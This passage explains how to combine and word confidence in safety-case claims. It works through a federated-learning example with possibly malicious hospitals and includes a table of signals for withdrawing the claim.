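Confidence in subclaims can lead to very different totals depending on how it is combined. For subclaims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate 55% by adding the doubts, 61% by multiplying the confidences and 99.7% by multiplying the doubts. The last figure applies only when each subclaim independently removes doubts about the same parent claim. It does not apply to the premises of a theorem, because its conclusion depends on all of them.

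A safer method is to assess the premises in order, asking how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold. The product of these conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that all the premises hold. In the hospital example, f should come before heterogeneity, because the range of variances is reliable only if at most two hospitals are malicious. Where several premises have a common cause, such as the shared software supplier, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of the dependencies with probabilities attached. Software can use it to calculate the combined probability.

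The final number still deserves little trust. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a simple product rises when someone deletes part of the argument. Removing the variance premise from the hospital example would raise it from 69% to 86%, although the conclusion would no longer follow. They therefore require reviewers to check the logic before calculating any probabilities. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence and found that all could give implausible results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that the values from Assurance 2.0 mean little in absolute terms and are useful only for comparison. The assessors could use them to see whether better audits or better tests would help more, but not to state that the model is "69% safe".

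### Wording the claim

"The model is robust to malicious hospitals" is not a claim that this evidence can support. Before training, the operator could instead write:

"If at most two of the 40 listed hospitals depart from the protocol during the run, and the variance of the other hospitals' exact gradients is at most 0.0175 at every model the run visits, then the final model's average loss on those other hospitals' stored records, including the penalty, will be within 0.05 of the lowest possible. This assumes the server runs the tested version of the aggregation program. The claim does not cover the loss at any single hospital, the loss on future patients, or hidden behaviour an attacker could trigger."

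The numbers matter because a reviewer can dispute them. A doctor may know that a children's hospital on the list differs greatly from the others, and a security officer may doubt the limit of two. Without the list of exclusions, readers might take "loss" to mean harm to any patient.

If the log shows that the variance limit held in all 30 rounds, the operator can drop that condition from the claim about the finished model. The limit on malicious hospitals must stay, because the operator relies on it to interpret the log. If the log does not show that the variance limit held, the claim remains conditional on that limit too. The operator can then test the model on trusted patient records before deployment. A good result is evidence that the model is accurate for similar patients, but not that the next training run will withstand attacks.

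### Signals for withdrawing the claim

The operator should decide before training which observations would require withdrawing the claim, because someone who wants to deploy a finished model has a motive to explain warnings away.

| Signal | What it shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital misses a round | The theorem does not cover the round | Repeat the round, or count the hospital as one of the two for the whole run |
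| Three hospitals send gradients longer than 1 | More than two have broken the protocol | Withdraw the claim |
| Every group of 38 hospitals has a variance above 0.0175 | The variance limit and f ≤ 2 cannot both be correct | Withdraw the claim and investigate |
| Only some groups have a variance above 0.0175 | The log cannot confirm the variance limit | Keep the condition in the claim |
| Hospitals report intrusions | The true f may be higher than expected | Count each as malicious, and withdraw the claim at three |
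| The aggregation program changes | Earlier tests covered a different version | Suspend the claim until new tests pass |
| A hospital joins, or its patients change | The evidence describes a different population | Make a new claim for the next run |

If all the premises hold, two malicious hospitals cannot trigger the alarm in the third row. A single malicious hospital can trigger the alarm in the fourth row, so that alarm should not stop the training. The absence of alarms proves much less than a third-row alarm does, because three malicious hospitals could attack while keeping at least one group's variance low.

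An alarm protects patients only if somebody acts on it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which an operator promises to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The operator has to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more. The estimated probabilities of success are 48%, 81% and 56%. Each later estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the three can be multiplied, which gives the whole process only a 22% chance of working. In the hospital example, the operator could shorten this chain by letting the server suspend training automatically and keeping each hospital's previous model ready for use.

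Some evidence will arrive after deployment. A hospital might discover in March that intruders controlled its computers during a training run in January. The model has not changed, but the operator now has to count that hospital as malicious. If it is the third malicious hospital, the claim about the January model no longer has any support, and the operator has to withdraw it even if the model still appears to work well.
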